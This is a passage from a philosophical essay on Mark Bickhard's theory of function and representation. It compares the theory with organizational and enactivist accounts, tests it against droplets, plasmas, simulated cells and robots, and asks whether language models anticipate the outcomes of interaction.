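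Mossio and colleagues also distinguish primary from secondary functions. A trait performs its primary function in the simplest way of life that keeps the trait in existence, and secondary functions arise in more complex ways of life. A nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and in a society with opticians it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses. The table compares these classifications with those that follow from Bickhard's distinction between serving a function and having one.

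| Case | Serving and having a function | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|
| A flame's heat melts its wax | The heat serves a function | No function |
| A person breathes in oxygen | The oxygen serves a function | Useful, but no function |
| A heart pumps blood | The heart serves and has the function | Primary function |
| The heart's thumping leads a doctor to a faulty valve | The thumping serves a function, but the heart does not have it | Possible secondary function |
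| A surgeon's mechanical pump replaces the heart | The pump serves and has the function | Apparently only useful, since the body did not make it |

The mechanical heart pump supports Bickhard's view, because a patient depends on it exactly as other people depend on their hearts, and it is hard to see why it should matter where the pump was made. Mossio and colleagues leave artifacts for later work.

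Bickhard's distinction helps him less with the flame than one might expect. If the heart has the function of pumping because the rest of the body depends on a pump, then the flame's heat *has* the function of melting wax, because the burning depends on molten wax. He would need a further condition to avoid this, and differentiation is an obvious candidate.

Yet differentiation may not exclude the flame either. The flame produces both the pool of molten wax that feeds the wick and the rising air that draws in oxygen, and these look like distinct structures that contribute in different ways. Mossio and colleagues would probably answer that they all belong to one pattern, but they would then have to explain why the membrane and the DNA don't. The boundary between flames and organisms may be gradual, as Bickhard's degrees of autonomy suggest.

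Because his account is so generous, "function" no longer means quite what biologists mean by it. He can accept this, because his account of error requires a norm that belongs to the system itself, and Mossio and colleagues agree with him on that point. They describe the central idea of Christensen and Bickhard's paper as fundamentally the same as their own. But they complain that the earlier account lacked precise definitions, and they suggest that this helps explain why philosophers of function took so little notice of it.

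### Eggs, stings and lucky accidents

If an organ's function is its contribution to the organism's persistence, the ovaries of a Pacific salmon have no function. The salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, and its ovaries do nothing to keep it alive. Yet biologists would count ovaries among the clearest examples of organs with functions.

Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive organs have no function for the individual. They suggest that organisms belong to larger systems that maintain themselves, such as a line of descent or an ecosystem. Each salmon helps to continue the line, and the line produces more salmon, so the ovaries contribute to a system that maintains itself. In 2009 they admitted that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such larger systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) is devoted to the problem.

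Christensen and Bickhard can give a similar answer, because they count species as autonomous systems and regard reproduction as the process that holds a species together. Ovaries then serve a function for the species because they contribute to its continuation, whether or not selection favoured them in the past. The answer differs in this respect from the etiological account, though it still seems to let history back in, since a species exists only across generations.

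The harder question is which larger system counts. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills his predecessor's cubs, which may help his own line and harm the pride. For Bickhard, a function is always relative to a system, so he can say that the killing is functional for the lion's line and dysfunctional for the pride. This is consistent, but it gives no single answer to whether the lion is behaving as he should.

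Self-sacrifice causes more trouble for the account of representation. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the bear's skin and tears out of her body. According to Bickhard's 2009 derivation, a system that starts an activity presupposes that the activity will help to maintain that system. Stinging a bear never helps to maintain the bee, so in the earlier notation no environment in which she stings a bear belongs to E(stinging). The account can't distinguish a well-judged sting from a pointless one, because her presupposition is false both when the bear flees and the colony survives and when the bear was only passing.

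Bickhard could plausibly make the colony the system whose persistence counts, since it feeds itself, regulates its temperature and replaces its workers. But the anticipation occurs in the bee, and she will not be there to register whether the colony survives. The 2024 definition applies more easily to the bee because it makes an anticipation true if the interaction succeeds, without requiring survival.

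Lucky benefits are another difficulty for the definition. Suppose a man's stiff knee makes him miss a bus that later goes off the road. The stiffness has helped him persist, so on the definition it served a function. Christensen and Bickhard report that many philosophers gave up on defining usefulness because, with enough imagination, almost anything can be useful. They answer that usefulness must follow some patterns, since otherwise selection could not favour useful traits. This is a good reason to think that there are patterns, but it doesn't show which benefits fall outside them.

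The distinction between serving and having a function resolves the example of the stiff knee, because nothing else in the man's body depends on the stiffness. Mossio and colleagues even allow accidental functions, since they hold that how often a contribution occurs makes no difference to whether it is a function.

Bigelow and Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it gives the organism a propensity to survive, which seems to exclude flukes. Mossio and colleagues cite Peter McLaughlin's objection that almost any effect would help in some possible situation, so every trait would have an endless list of functions. Bickhard's occasional wording, that an activity presupposes conditions in which it is *likely* to help, raises the same question of which situations to include.

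If he drops "likely", an anticipation can be true by accident. For example, a bacterium that swims after a sugar it can't digest may happen to escape an amoeba by doing so. The swimming has helped it persist, so the anticipation's presupposition was true. This alone is not a serious problem, because a person's lucky guess can also be true. But a lucky guess is about the thing that makes it true. The swimming helped because of the amoeba, and nothing in the bacterium responds to amoebas.

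### What enactivists share with Bickhard

Enactivism grew out of work by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They described a living cell as autopoietic, or self-producing, because its processes continually make the components that carry them out. Bickhard dates the beginnings of both enactivism and interactivism to within a few years of 1970 and thinks they share the central insight that cognition belongs to living systems as such. Both also trace norms to how a living thing maintains itself.

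Evan Thompson, one of the founders of enactivism, explains its current definition of autonomy in *The Enactive Approach*. A scientist interferes with one process after another, notes which others stop as a result, and draws an arrow from each process to those that need it. Some processes may form a network in which each one needs at least one other member and is needed by at least one other, which Thompson calls operational closure. In a cell, the membrane keeps the reactions inside from dispersing, and the reactions produce the materials that repair the membrane. A closed network can still depend on things outside it, as plants depend on sunlight but do nothing to sustain the Sun.

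Because some trivial systems are closed in this sense, Thompson adds that the processes must be precarious, meaning that each would stop without the others. A cell is always decaying and has to keep taking in energy and matter to delay its breakdown.

One of Bickhard's objections to definitions of this kind is that they direct attention to how an organism's parts depend on one another, when the most basic relation is between the organism and its surroundings. In his view, a living thing consists of the processes that maintain its distance from equilibrium, and doesn't merely require that distance as an engine requires fuel.

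Bickhard also objects that early definitions didn't allow for degrees, since a cell either produces itself or doesn't. An organism that learns or adapts has to change while remaining the same system. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, tried to address this in 2005 by adding "adaptivity", an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits within which it can survive. Bickhard considers this addition ad hoc and thinks recursive self-maintenance already covers such changes. He also thinks that "precarious" is itself a normative word, and that enactivists use it without explaining how the norm arises.

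This last charge seems too strong against Thompson's version, which explains precariousness by saying that a process would run down without the network. That is a physical fact, close to the asymmetry between a mouse and a pebble from which Bickhard derives his norms. Thompson also states that the system needs energy and matter from outside. The two accounts then differ mostly in emphasis, although Bickhard's ladder explains more clearly what a switch between activities adds.

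Another of Bickhard's arguments applies to his own theory as well. Crabgrass spreads by runners, some alive, some dead and some decaying, so there may be no fact about how many plants a field of it contains. He therefore doubts the enactivist claim that every living process creates an identity of its own. But his account of function has the same difficulty, because a contribution to persistence has to be a contribution to the persistence of something. If a runner draws water from its neighbours and they die, whether it has fed the plant or damaged it depends on what counts as the plant.

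### Whether minds need representation

Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch presented enaction as an alternative to representation in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. They took a representation to be an internal structure that has meaning because it corresponds to things in an independent world. On their view, an organism instead "brings forth" a world of things that matter to it. Thompson gives the example of bacteria that feed on sucrose. The chemical structure of sucrose doesn't depend on bacteria, but sucrose is food only for something with a suitable metabolism.

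Bickhard accepts almost all of this. They reject the definition of representation that he calls encodingism, and he agrees that what swimming presupposes depends on the kind of bacterium. But he concludes that representation must be something other than correspondence, while enactivists generally conclude that basic minds don't need representation. He says in a footnote that his model is consistent with the basic intuitions of enactivism, though not with its formal definitions.

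Thompson clarified his position on this in an exchange with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who asked how an animal could fit its behaviour to its surroundings so well without an internal model of them. Thompson replied that brain states vary along with stimuli, but that this doesn't give them meaning. Until somebody offers a theory of how such states get their content, he said, the claim that representation explains behaviour is vacuous. Piccinini then offered one in the spirit of Dretske and Millikan, on which a state represents a fact if it carries information about that fact and has the function of doing so to guide the organism. Thompson doubted that biological functions are definite enough to settle what a state means.

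Neither of them considered Bickhard's proposal, which doesn't require the correlation or the history of selection. Bickhard designed it as the kind of theory of content that Thompson found missing.

Bickhard also argues that the enactivists' own account requires truth and falsehood. They say that organisms engage in "sense-making", which includes sensitivity to dangerous or beneficial trends. Bickhard argues that how an animal makes sense of a situation depends on what it acquired in the past, which may be wrong about the present, and that anything that can be wrong has a truth value. He adds that enactivists often describe behaviour in terms of what an organism could do, without explaining how these possibilities are available to the organism or influence what it does.

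An enactivist could reply that a bacterium needs no state that marks its possibilities, because it just responds to rising or falling sugar. This seems right for the bacterium, but it is much less plausible for a woman who drives home to get a cold drink from her refrigerator. The drink is not in front of her, so something in her has to make the possibility of getting it affect what she does. She can also be wrong about that possibility, since somebody may already have drunk it.

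### A fly, or only a successful flick

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a more radical enactivism in their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism: Basic Minds without Content*. They hold that something has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. In their view, a brain state that merely correlates with the presence of a fly doesn't do this. They think animals can be directed at things and respond to them skilfully without content, which arises only with language and shared practices.

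Bickhard calls their argument invalid because it proceeds by elimination. They argue against theories that explain content by information or computation, then conclude that basic minds have no representations, without having eliminated his own theory. This is a fair reply to the argument as he describes it, but someone who shares their view can object directly to his use of anticipation to explain representation. Suppose a traveller braces herself for a heavy suitcase, but it is empty and flies up. Her muscles were ready for the wrong load. One can call this a failure of readiness without saying that her muscles made a false claim, just as a key can fail in the wrong lock without being false.

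Bickhard's best answer comes from indications that an animal never acts on. Suppose a frog has indications of food on its left and on its right, and flicks its tongue to the left. A moving shadow caused the indication on the right. The frog didn't try that side, so nothing failed there, but the indication was still wrong about what the frog could have done. It makes sense to call such a state false. An opponent may compare it to a key in somebody's pocket, which is also wrong for the nearest door without having failed. But nobody has applied the key to that door, whereas the frog's indication concerns a particular place. What the frog detected there produced the indication, which then played a part in the choice between left and right.

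This gives the frog a state that can be true or false, but the state is not yet about a fly. In *Toward a Model of Functional Brain Processes I*, Bickhard (2015) admits that indications of interaction "do not seem to be much like more familiar sorts of representations". To account for the familiar sorts, he relies on connections among these indications, such as the web that represents a toy block for a child.

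A frog's web seems too poor for this. Frogs generally ignore dead flies, so the indication that flicking its tongue will lead to eating lapses once the fly stops moving. The block remains available to the child when she puts it down and leaves the room, but nothing comparable keeps the fly available to the frog. A cat that has chased a mouse into a hole has a better claim. It may wait at the hole or go to another exit and wait there, so it anticipates the same mouse in several places and by several routes.

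Hutto and Myin are probably right that the frog doesn't represent a fly. They also deny that the frog has any content at all, so they have to explain how content began. If content depends on shared practices, children might first learn to conform when adults correct them and only later come to mean something. But the first speakers had no adults who already meant something to correct them. Bickhard's theory has an advantage here because its simplest contents don't depend on shared practices.

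### Arrows and circles

Some critics doubt that such simple systems should be described as having purposes or making errors. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, observe that nobody thinks a river moves according to its own purposes or that a candle flame seeks oxygen, and they ask why a bacterium should be described differently. They are criticizing Thompson's enactivism and don't discuss Bickhard, but his theory also begins with a flame and a bacterium.

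Many people have thought that living things differ from machines in how they are organised. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, defenders of the organizational account often trace their view to Immanuel Kant's idea of a natural purpose as an "organised and self-organising being". Thompson likewise says that living things determine their own behaviour, whereas designers determine how a bank machine behaves. Villalobos and Ward reply, following Maturana, that a washing machine also does what its own structure makes it do, and a person who presses the button only sets it off. In this sense every physical system determines its own behaviour, so self-determination doesn't separate living things from machines.

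Thompson also appeals to the loop in which the bacterium's movement depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on how it moves. Villalobos and Ward contrast an arrow, which begins somewhere, ends somewhere and points at something, with a circle, which has no beginning, end or direction. They argue that if the bacterium and its surroundings form a circle, nothing in the circle makes one part the target of the rest. People think the bacterium aims at something in the water because they stand outside it, in the part of the loop they call its environment.

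Thompson also mentions that bacteria respond to some things and not to others. Flames do too, since a flame depends on the oxygen in the air while the nitrogen and argon make no difference to it. Similarly, hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag. Villalobos and Ward conclude that neither a loop nor a selective response alone makes a system purposive. The two together might, but that would need an explanation.

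Bickhard can supply part of an explanation. If the loop between a bacterium and the water around it breaks, the bacterium dies but the water remains. This asymmetry doesn't depend on the observer, and it gives a reason to speak of what is good or bad for the bacterium. But the same asymmetry exists between a flame and the air, so it can't show that the bacterium or the flame aims at anything.

Anticipation adds a direction in time. A runner on a circular track may expect to reach the finishing line within a minute, even though the track has no beginning or end. Similarly, a frog's indication comes before the outcome, which then matches it or doesn't. This reply works for animals that form indications, but less well for the bacterium, which may only respond to changes in sugar as they happen.

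How far purposive language applies to a system therefore depends on what the system can do. A draught is bad for a flame in the limited sense that it puts the flame out. A bacterium can also pick an activity that doesn't suit its surroundings, and a frog can be wrong about an action it could have taken but didn't. None of this shows that a flame seeks oxygen or that a bacterium values sugar.

A follower of Maturana could accept all these facts and still reject the word "mistake". On that view, a bacterium that starves in false sugar just ceases to exist, as a river does when its source dries up. It is hard to say what the word adds for a creature whose errors never change its behavior. It adds more for an animal that learns, because the difference between what the animal anticipated and what happened helps explain why it behaves differently next time.

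## 2007 to 2026: droplets, simulations, robots and plasmas as tests of the ladder

Bickhard's ladder goes from the candle flame to the bacterium. A flame can only burn, while a bacterium has receptors, motors, a membrane and a great many kinds of protein. His definition of recursive self-maintenance doesn't require all this machinery, so something much simpler than a bacterium might satisfy it. Since 2007, chemists, physicists and modellers have produced several things that seem to lie between the flame and the bacterium.

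### Droplets that swim

In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues reported oil droplets that swim through water. The oil contained a compound that reacts with alkaline water at the droplet's surface to form a kind of soap. Soap lowers surface tension, so if one side of the droplet has slightly more of it, the other side pulls the surface towards itself. This backward flow, called a Marangoni flow, moves the droplet forwards. The droplets also move along chemical gradients, as bacteria do. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, quote Hanczyc as describing a "homeodynamic state from which cognitive processes may emerge".

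Jin, Krüger and Maaß (2016), in *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers*, measured how self-propelling oil droplets steer in water containing a surfactant, a soap-like substance whose molecules gather in tiny clusters called micelles. Empty micelles pick up oil from the droplet, which drives the flow that moves it, so the droplet heads for water with more empty micelles. When Jin and colleagues set up a gradient of micelles, the droplets followed it through a maze of very narrow channels. In a second experiment, droplets went one after another into a channel that forked. Each left a trail of water with few empty micelles, and the next droplet tended to take the other branch. The effect faded as the trail dispersed.

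The micelles dissolve the droplet, so heading for more of them presumably shortens its life, although an observer might think the droplets were grazing and avoiding places that others had already grazed. In water without surfactant, the droplet would last much longer but would not swim. A constant supply of micelles therefore sustains the movement rather than the droplet. The movement also helps to keep itself going by carrying the droplet out of its own depleted trail, much as the hot gas rising from a flame draws in fresh oxygen.

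So the movement is self-maintenant in roughly the way a flame is, to the droplet's detriment. It isn't recursively self-maintenant, because the droplet has no second activity to switch to, and the same flow propels and steers it. The experiment supports Villalobos and Ward on one point, because it shows that a thing can climb a gradient, the behavior that makes a bacterium look purposeful, without benefiting from it.

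Droplet researchers often speak of "life-like behavior". *Spatiotemporal characterization of emergent behavior of self-propelled oil droplet* (2024) criticizes the phrase as loose and defines it as self-sustained, adaptive and nonlinear dynamics in systems far from equilibrium. The droplets would fit this definition, but it leaves out whether the adaptation benefits the droplet. The same is true of more elaborate cases that *Artificial life of an active droplets system* (2025) cites, such as droplets that carry living cells and droplets that interact like predator and prey by exchanging oil.

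### Dust held together by a plasma

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons. If it contains fine dust, the grains pick up charge and repel one another. But a constant stream of ions and electrons onto the grains changes the charge around them, so that at certain distances they attract. The grains can then form crystals, strings and even helices, which fall apart when the stream stops. Tsytovich and colleagues suggested in 2007 that such helices might be "inorganic living matter". Hinrichs and colleagues don't go that far. They argue that dusty plasmas meet the physical conditions for autonomy in Bickhard's sense but have no heredity, and they propose four diagnostics for these conditions:

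1. Energy throughput. Usable energy must flow in at some minimum rate, and the system must give off entropy to its surroundings. A pebble fails this test.
2. Organizational closure, the mutual dependence of processes that Mossio and colleagues use to define functions. Hinrichs and colleagues measure it by prediction. They divide the information that the system's present state carries about its next state by the information that the surroundings carry about it. The ratio must be much greater than 1. A correction factor brings it down to zero if the system has no link with its surroundings, since an isolated pebble also predicts its own future very well.
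3. Information maintenance. Let *h* be how unpredictable the system's next state is, given its present one. The measure is *h* with the energy supply off minus *h* with the supply on, and it must be positive.
4. Regulated noise sensitivity. Random disturbance must increase the system's order to some extent, but not beyond a maximum, and it must not reduce closure.

The third diagnostic quantifies Bickhard's isolation test. If the uncertainty in a grain's next position is 2 bits per second with the power on and 5 with it off, the measure is the difference, 3 bits per second. A hard disk keeps its contents whether or not it has power, so *h* and the measure are both about zero.

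Hinrichs and colleagues tested the last three diagnostics on two simulations. One was a standard model of Bénard convection, which persists only because of heat from outside. The other, their example of a system that maintains itself, was a Gray–Scott system, in which one chemical consumes another and forms spots that grow and divide. They reduced the pattern at each moment to one number, which measured how much it varied from place to place.

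| Diagnostic | Convection | Self-maintaining spots |
|---|---|---|
| Information maintenance (normalized) | +0.69 ± 0.17 | −0.69 ± 0.10 |
| Closure (share of prediction due to the system's own past) | 0.948 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.013 |
| Noise sensitivity (dimensionless) | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 1.07 ± 0.20 |

The first and third differences were in the opposite direction to the one they had preregistered, and the second was too small to matter much. They explain that a single number reflects how active a pattern is, and that spots that drift and divide are more active than rigid rolls of fluid. They therefore do not claim to have measured a difference in closure.

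The diagnostic may have problems beyond the choice of number. Convection should score well on information maintenance, because the diagnostic measures how much a pattern depends on its supply, and Bénard cells exist only while heat flows and orders the fluid. A flame differs from them in helping to provide its own supply. As for closure, if the share in the table is the part of the combined prediction that comes from the system's own past, then 0.948 corresponds to a ratio of about 18 to 1. That already looks like "much greater than 1", so the example chosen for its lack of closure would pass.

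Hinrichs and colleagues got a better result by counting the connected patches in each pattern. They found 64 in the convection, averaging 52 cells of the simulation grid, and 192 among the spots, averaging 14. The fraction of the area that the pattern filled was almost the same, 0.65 and 0.68. But they concede that division into many small pieces accompanies closure in this case and is not the same thing.

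Their other comparison is a digital soup of short programs that run on one another and sometimes begin to copy themselves. They detect copying by subtracting the soup's compressed size, in bits per byte, from the entropy of its individual bytes. Both are about 8 for random bytes, so the difference is about zero. If the soup consists of thousands of copies of one 64-byte program in which no byte occurs twice, the entropy is 6 bits per byte but the compressed size is close to zero, so the difference is nearly 6. In their runs, the difference rose from about zero to a lasting plateau when self-replication began, and stayed near zero if it never did. They point out that a regular pattern that doesn't replicate could also raise the difference.

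The soup therefore has measured heredity. They assign its closure a value of zero, without measuring it, because the soup runs on a computer, which can stop and resume, whereas a plasma structure can't.

The plasma itself isn't in the table. There is good evidence that it takes in energy and produces entropy, since physicists can track every grain and have measured entropy production directly. The case for closure relies on a description of the helices, in which the strings channel the flow of plasma and the flow provides the attraction that holds the strings together. According to the abstract, plasmas satisfy every condition, but the measurements don't establish that.

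Hinrichs and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory plasmas depend on a radio-frequency voltage and a gas flow supplied from outside. The chemist's vat likewise depends on its pumps. A flame doesn't make its own wax either, but its heat turns solid wax into fuel. The plasma is self-maintenant if the strings similarly turn the ion flow into something that sustains them, and otherwise it belongs in the same class as Bénard cells.

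They go further and say that the plasma is recursively self-maintenant, because its structure changes when the voltage or the confinement changes. This doesn't follow, since water also changes its structure when the temperature drops. To put the plasma on the same rung as the bacterium, an experimenter would have to show that the new arrangement lets the cloud persist in conditions where the old one would have broken up.

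### A cell that steers by its own metabolism

The clearest intermediate case so far is a simulated cell with no receptors, described in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010). Its metabolism is a single reaction, in which a catalyst uses a material and a source of energy to make more of itself. The catalyst steadily breaks down, so the reaction dies away unless the cell takes in more of both resources. At every step the cell either swims straight ahead or tumbles to face a random direction, and the chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst.

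This rule alone brings cells to food. If the chance of tumbling is 1 in 100, a cell swims for about 100 steps between tumbles and travels far. If the chance is 1 in 2, it changes direction about every other step and stays near where it started. Hungry cells therefore wander, while well-fed cells stay where they are. Egbert and colleagues placed 100 cells in a square with food at the centre, and the cells collected around the food.

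The experimenters then spread a second kind of food evenly over the square, and the cells no longer gathered at the first because they were already well fed where they were. In another run, two kinds of food lay in two corners and the cells collected at both. Halfway through, the experimenters added a chemical everywhere that blocked the use of one food, and the cells left that food's corner but stayed in the other. A poison that interfered with the metabolism drove cells away, although nothing in them was built to recognise it.

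The fifth experiment made the cells' response to food depend on what they had already absorbed. Food lay on the right of the square, but a cell could use it only after taking in another substance, which occurred in a strip on the left. At first the cells swam past the food. Those that later happened to pass through the strip stopped at the food when they reached it, while the others continued to swim past.

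This bears on the bacterium that starves in false sugar, an example with some basis in experiment. Egbert and colleagues cite a 1969 finding by the biologist Julius Adler that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't digest. The simulated cell would not do this. A substance it can't use doesn't raise its catalyst, so it keeps wandering. Some real bacteria behave similarly. *Azospirillum brasilense* is not attracted to indigestible imitations of its foods, and it stops responding to a food when its ability to digest that food is blocked.

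In the notation used earlier, the simulated cell's detector is the process that its activity has to sustain, so the set P, where things go as the system is ready for, lies much closer to the set E, where the activity helps it persist. The two still differ, because a slow poison that left the metabolism running at first but later destroyed the membrane would not make the cell move. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found with a similar model that behaviour guided only by metabolism fails to prolong survival in some situations. Behaviour guided only by the surroundings also fails in some situations, and a simple switch can combine the two. There is evidence that *E. coli* uses both.

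The cell has two activities, a state that differs between good and bad conditions, and a link from that state to the activities, so it nominally meets the definition of recursive self-maintenance. But the model is a proof of concept with hand-chosen parameters, and swimming uses no energy, so an unlucky search never exhausts the cell. Within the simulation the cell has something close to a stake, but it has no anticipation, because nothing in it indicates how a swim will turn out.

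### What a minimal case must show

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) compares three minimal models of how a simple system might follow norms. It requires the system to respond now to differences between better and worse. Behaviour that helps the system only by accident or because of past selection doesn't meet this standard.

In 2014 Barandiaran and Egbert built a model that separates setting a norm from following it. It describes a simple metabolism by two quantities, food and catalyst. For each state, they worked out how much extra food the system would need to get back to where it can survive. They call the resulting map of arrows the system's "normative field". The field exists whether or not the system responds to it, just as people ought to avoid strong radiation even though they can't sense it. The system in the model acts to increase its food, which usually keeps it alive, but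 Barandiaran and Egbert had to add that tendency separately. They call such norm-following blind, and suggest that it would stop being blind if the processes that set the norm had any effect on behaviour, as the metabolism does in the cell that steers by its catalyst.

The comparison's physical example comes from ecological psychology, which studies animals together with their surroundings. Experimenters put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied 26,000 volts. After about 40 seconds the beads joined into a branching tree that reached the wall of the dish, and the rate of entropy production rose sharply. The tree repairs itself, moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get round obstacles. It seems to act in order to persist. But its behaviour can also be explained as a drift towards whatever state produces entropy fastest, with survival as a side effect.

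To decide whether the tree is responsible for its own behaviour, *The Challenge of Normativity* asks which quantities the tree affects in return. The tree uses up charge on the surface of the oil, and the remaining charge affects where the tree moves. The voltage also affects the tree, but the tree does not affect the voltage. If the tree persists because of quantities like the voltage, the experimental set-up is responsible for its persistence. The comparison leaves open whether the tree is responsible. The same question applies to the voltage that sustains a laboratory plasma.

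The remaining model is the autogen, proposed by the American anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It combines a set of molecules that speed up one another's production with a shell that assembles itself, as the coats of viruses do. The molecules produce the shell's building blocks as a by-product, and the shell keeps the molecules from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and rebuild it. *The Challenge of Normativity* grants that the autogen is an individual in a stronger sense than the tree, but objects that it can only hold itself together and repair itself. Unlike the tree, it doesn't move, search or adjust to finer differences in its surroundings. The explanation of why it has a useful arrangement also relies on selection.

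This comparison gives two requirements for a minimal case. First, the system must tend to follow a gradient that roughly tracks what is good for it, and this tendency must belong to the processes that maintain the system. Second, those processes must affect the quantities that direct the tendency. The system can meet the first requirement by following a substitute, such as sugar or its catalyst, without measuring its own prospects of survival. Bickhard's theory also needs such a substitute, as the example of false sugar showed.

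Of the cases here, the simulated cell comes closest to meeting both requirements. The droplet fails because the gradient it follows is bad for it. *Azospirillum* looks like a living example, though a bacterium is hardly minimal. Neither requirement involves anticipation, so a system could meet both and still contain nothing that is true or false in the way a frog's indication is.

### Machines that anticipate

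Some artificial agents have the opposite combination. The French computer scientist Olivier Georgeon, working in a tradition that goes back to Piaget, builds agents that learn from the outcomes of their own interactions. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) describes how such agents work. At each step, the agent chooses an intended interaction, which pairs an action with the response it expects. It then acts, and the surroundings may or may not respond that way. The agent also combines consecutive interactions into longer sequences, which it can later intend as a whole.

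The robot vacuum cleaner could already register that an interaction had not ended as indicated. An agent of Georgeon's kind also learns from such outcomes. Suppose the robot intends "roll forward, no bump", but the switch closes, so it has instead carried out "roll forward, bump". If that interaction has often led to "turn left, no bump" and then "roll forward, no bump", the robot can store the three as one interaction and try them together the next time it hits something. Its web of possibilities grows from its own experience, as the child's does with the toy block. It therefore does better than the bacterium on anticipation and system-detectable error.

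Georgeon and Riegler (2019) make a stronger claim in *CASH only*. They say that a computational agent gains "constitutive autonomy", the capacity to keep developing its own constitution and its relation to its surroundings, when it acquires new processes as patterns of interaction that it can learn, simulate internally and carry out. Bickhard's autonomy instead concerns whether a system can keep itself in existence. Georgeon and Riegler's agent would keep running even if all its intentions failed, and its designer generally sets its preferences by assigning values to interactions. In this respect it is like the program that learns a board game.

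Bickhard's view of robots depends on what they are made of. In an interview with Faggella (2015), *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, he says that a robot with a battery moves closer to equilibrium as the battery runs down, and that each of its parts is like a rock. A robot that plugs itself in when its battery is low is a harder case, since it has a detector, two activities and a switch, and recharging keeps its activity going. But it maintains only its operation, because its body needs no maintenance, at least for years at a time. If it fails to reach the socket, it stops, and its owner can charge it a month later with nothing lost, whereas a bacterium that fails to reach food breaks down, including the parts that did the switching.

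The same reasoning leads Bickhard to doubt that robots can be social in the full sense. He argues that taking part in a social relation involves having a stake in it, as a friend has in a friendship, and that an agent with no stake in its own existence can't have a stake in existing as a friend or a colleague. He is replying to the view that a good enough simulation of social behaviour is social behaviour, just as simulating the running of a program amounts to running it. His argument depends on the premise that all stakes grow out of the stake in one's own existence. A critic could reject that premise, but would then have to explain where else a robot's stake might come from.

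In Faggella's account, Bickhard says that computers could never have norms, but he doesn't rule out that engineers may one day build robots that are far from equilibrium. He also says that robots are too complicated to design fully in advance, so they will have to learn to get around as infants do, and that a robot could begin to have a stake by maintaining what it has learned and what it has become through learning. This would work only if the robot's errors put its learning at risk. Storing sequences, as Georgeon's agents do, isn't enough, because a stored sequence can stay in memory however often it fails. A designer could make failed sequences fade, but the robot would then lose only the anticipations that proved wrong, whereas a bacterium that swims the wrong way for too long loses the ability to swim at all.

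## 2022 to 2026: does a language model anticipate the outcomes of interaction?

Georgeon's agents choose an interaction together with the response they expect, and then find out whether that response came. A language model also predicts the next token at every step. Whether this meets Bickhard's condition for representation depends on what the prediction is about and what happens when it fails. These questions are separate from whether a machine has an existence to maintain.

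Bickhard himself does not appear to have written about language models. *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), an interview about his theory on the Brain Inspired podcast, came out more than a year before ChatGPT. *Interactivism in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez Muñoz, Ip and colleagues, 2022) uses his theory to draw up design principles for voice assistants but reports no experiment. *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* (Gregoromichelaki, 2025) cites him in arguing that recent advances in AI count against the view that agents work by manipulating internal symbols.

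### Four kinds of prediction

Models and agents predict things in several situations, and Bickhard's theory gives a different verdict on each.

| Situation | What the system predicts | What can contradict it | What changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on existing text | The next token | The token the writer used | The weights |
| Generating text | The next token | Nothing outside the text | Nothing beyond the added token |
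| Reading a tool's result | How an action will turn out, if it predicts this at all | The result | What the agent does next |
| Reinforcement learning on actions | In some designs, the score | The score | The weights |

During its initial training, a model predicts text that people have already written, and its errors change the weights. So there is a prediction, something that can go against it, and a lasting effect. What is missing is interaction. In Bickhard's pair of coupled machines, the next state of the environment depends on what the system puts out. In training it doesn't, because the next word of an old newspaper article stays the same whatever the model predicts. The rule for the environment shrinks to

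e(t+1) = G( e(t) )

A person who guesses the end of each sentence while reading a novel is in the same position. Bickhard would probably treat this as the limiting case of contact, in which a system sorts its inputs without acting on anything.

A probability is also harder to contradict than the robot vacuum cleaner's indication that it will end in state B. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, the best possible model gives heads a probability of 0.5 and still has an error of 0.69 on every toss. A model that gives heads 0.9 has an error of 0.11 when heads comes up and 2.30 when tails does, an average of 1.20. No single toss shows that this model's forecast is wrong. Training doesn't need one to, since it only has to lower the average error.

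When a trained model reads text that somebody else wrote, its weights stay fixed. It computes a prediction at each position, and its later computations can use both the states that produced the prediction and the word that actually followed. A surprising word may therefore change how the model processes the rest of the text, but the model did nothing to produce that word.

Text generation is the weakest case for saying that a language model anticipates the outcomes of interaction, because the token that follows each prediction is drawn from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 as the capital of France and the program happens to draw "Lyon". The result depends on the random draw and not on any fact about France. The model's predictions about the world may be false, but such errors can't be detected from the generated text alone.

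A generated text can conflict with itself, for example if a model outputs a total and later a check that gives a different one. Checking for coherence can detect this error but can't show which figure is wrong. Rodríguez Muñoz and colleagues want spoken dialogue systems to monitor whether an utterance was completed, interrupted or withdrawn. If a system expected to finish a sentence and registered that the user had cut it off, it would have tested its expectation against an event it did not produce.

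An agent meets such things all the time. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write an agent's choice of its next action as

a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ(≤t) )

Here *g* is the goal, τ is the record of all reasoning, actions and observations so far, and π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The observations depend partly on the agent's own actions, so both halves of Bickhard's coupled system are now present.

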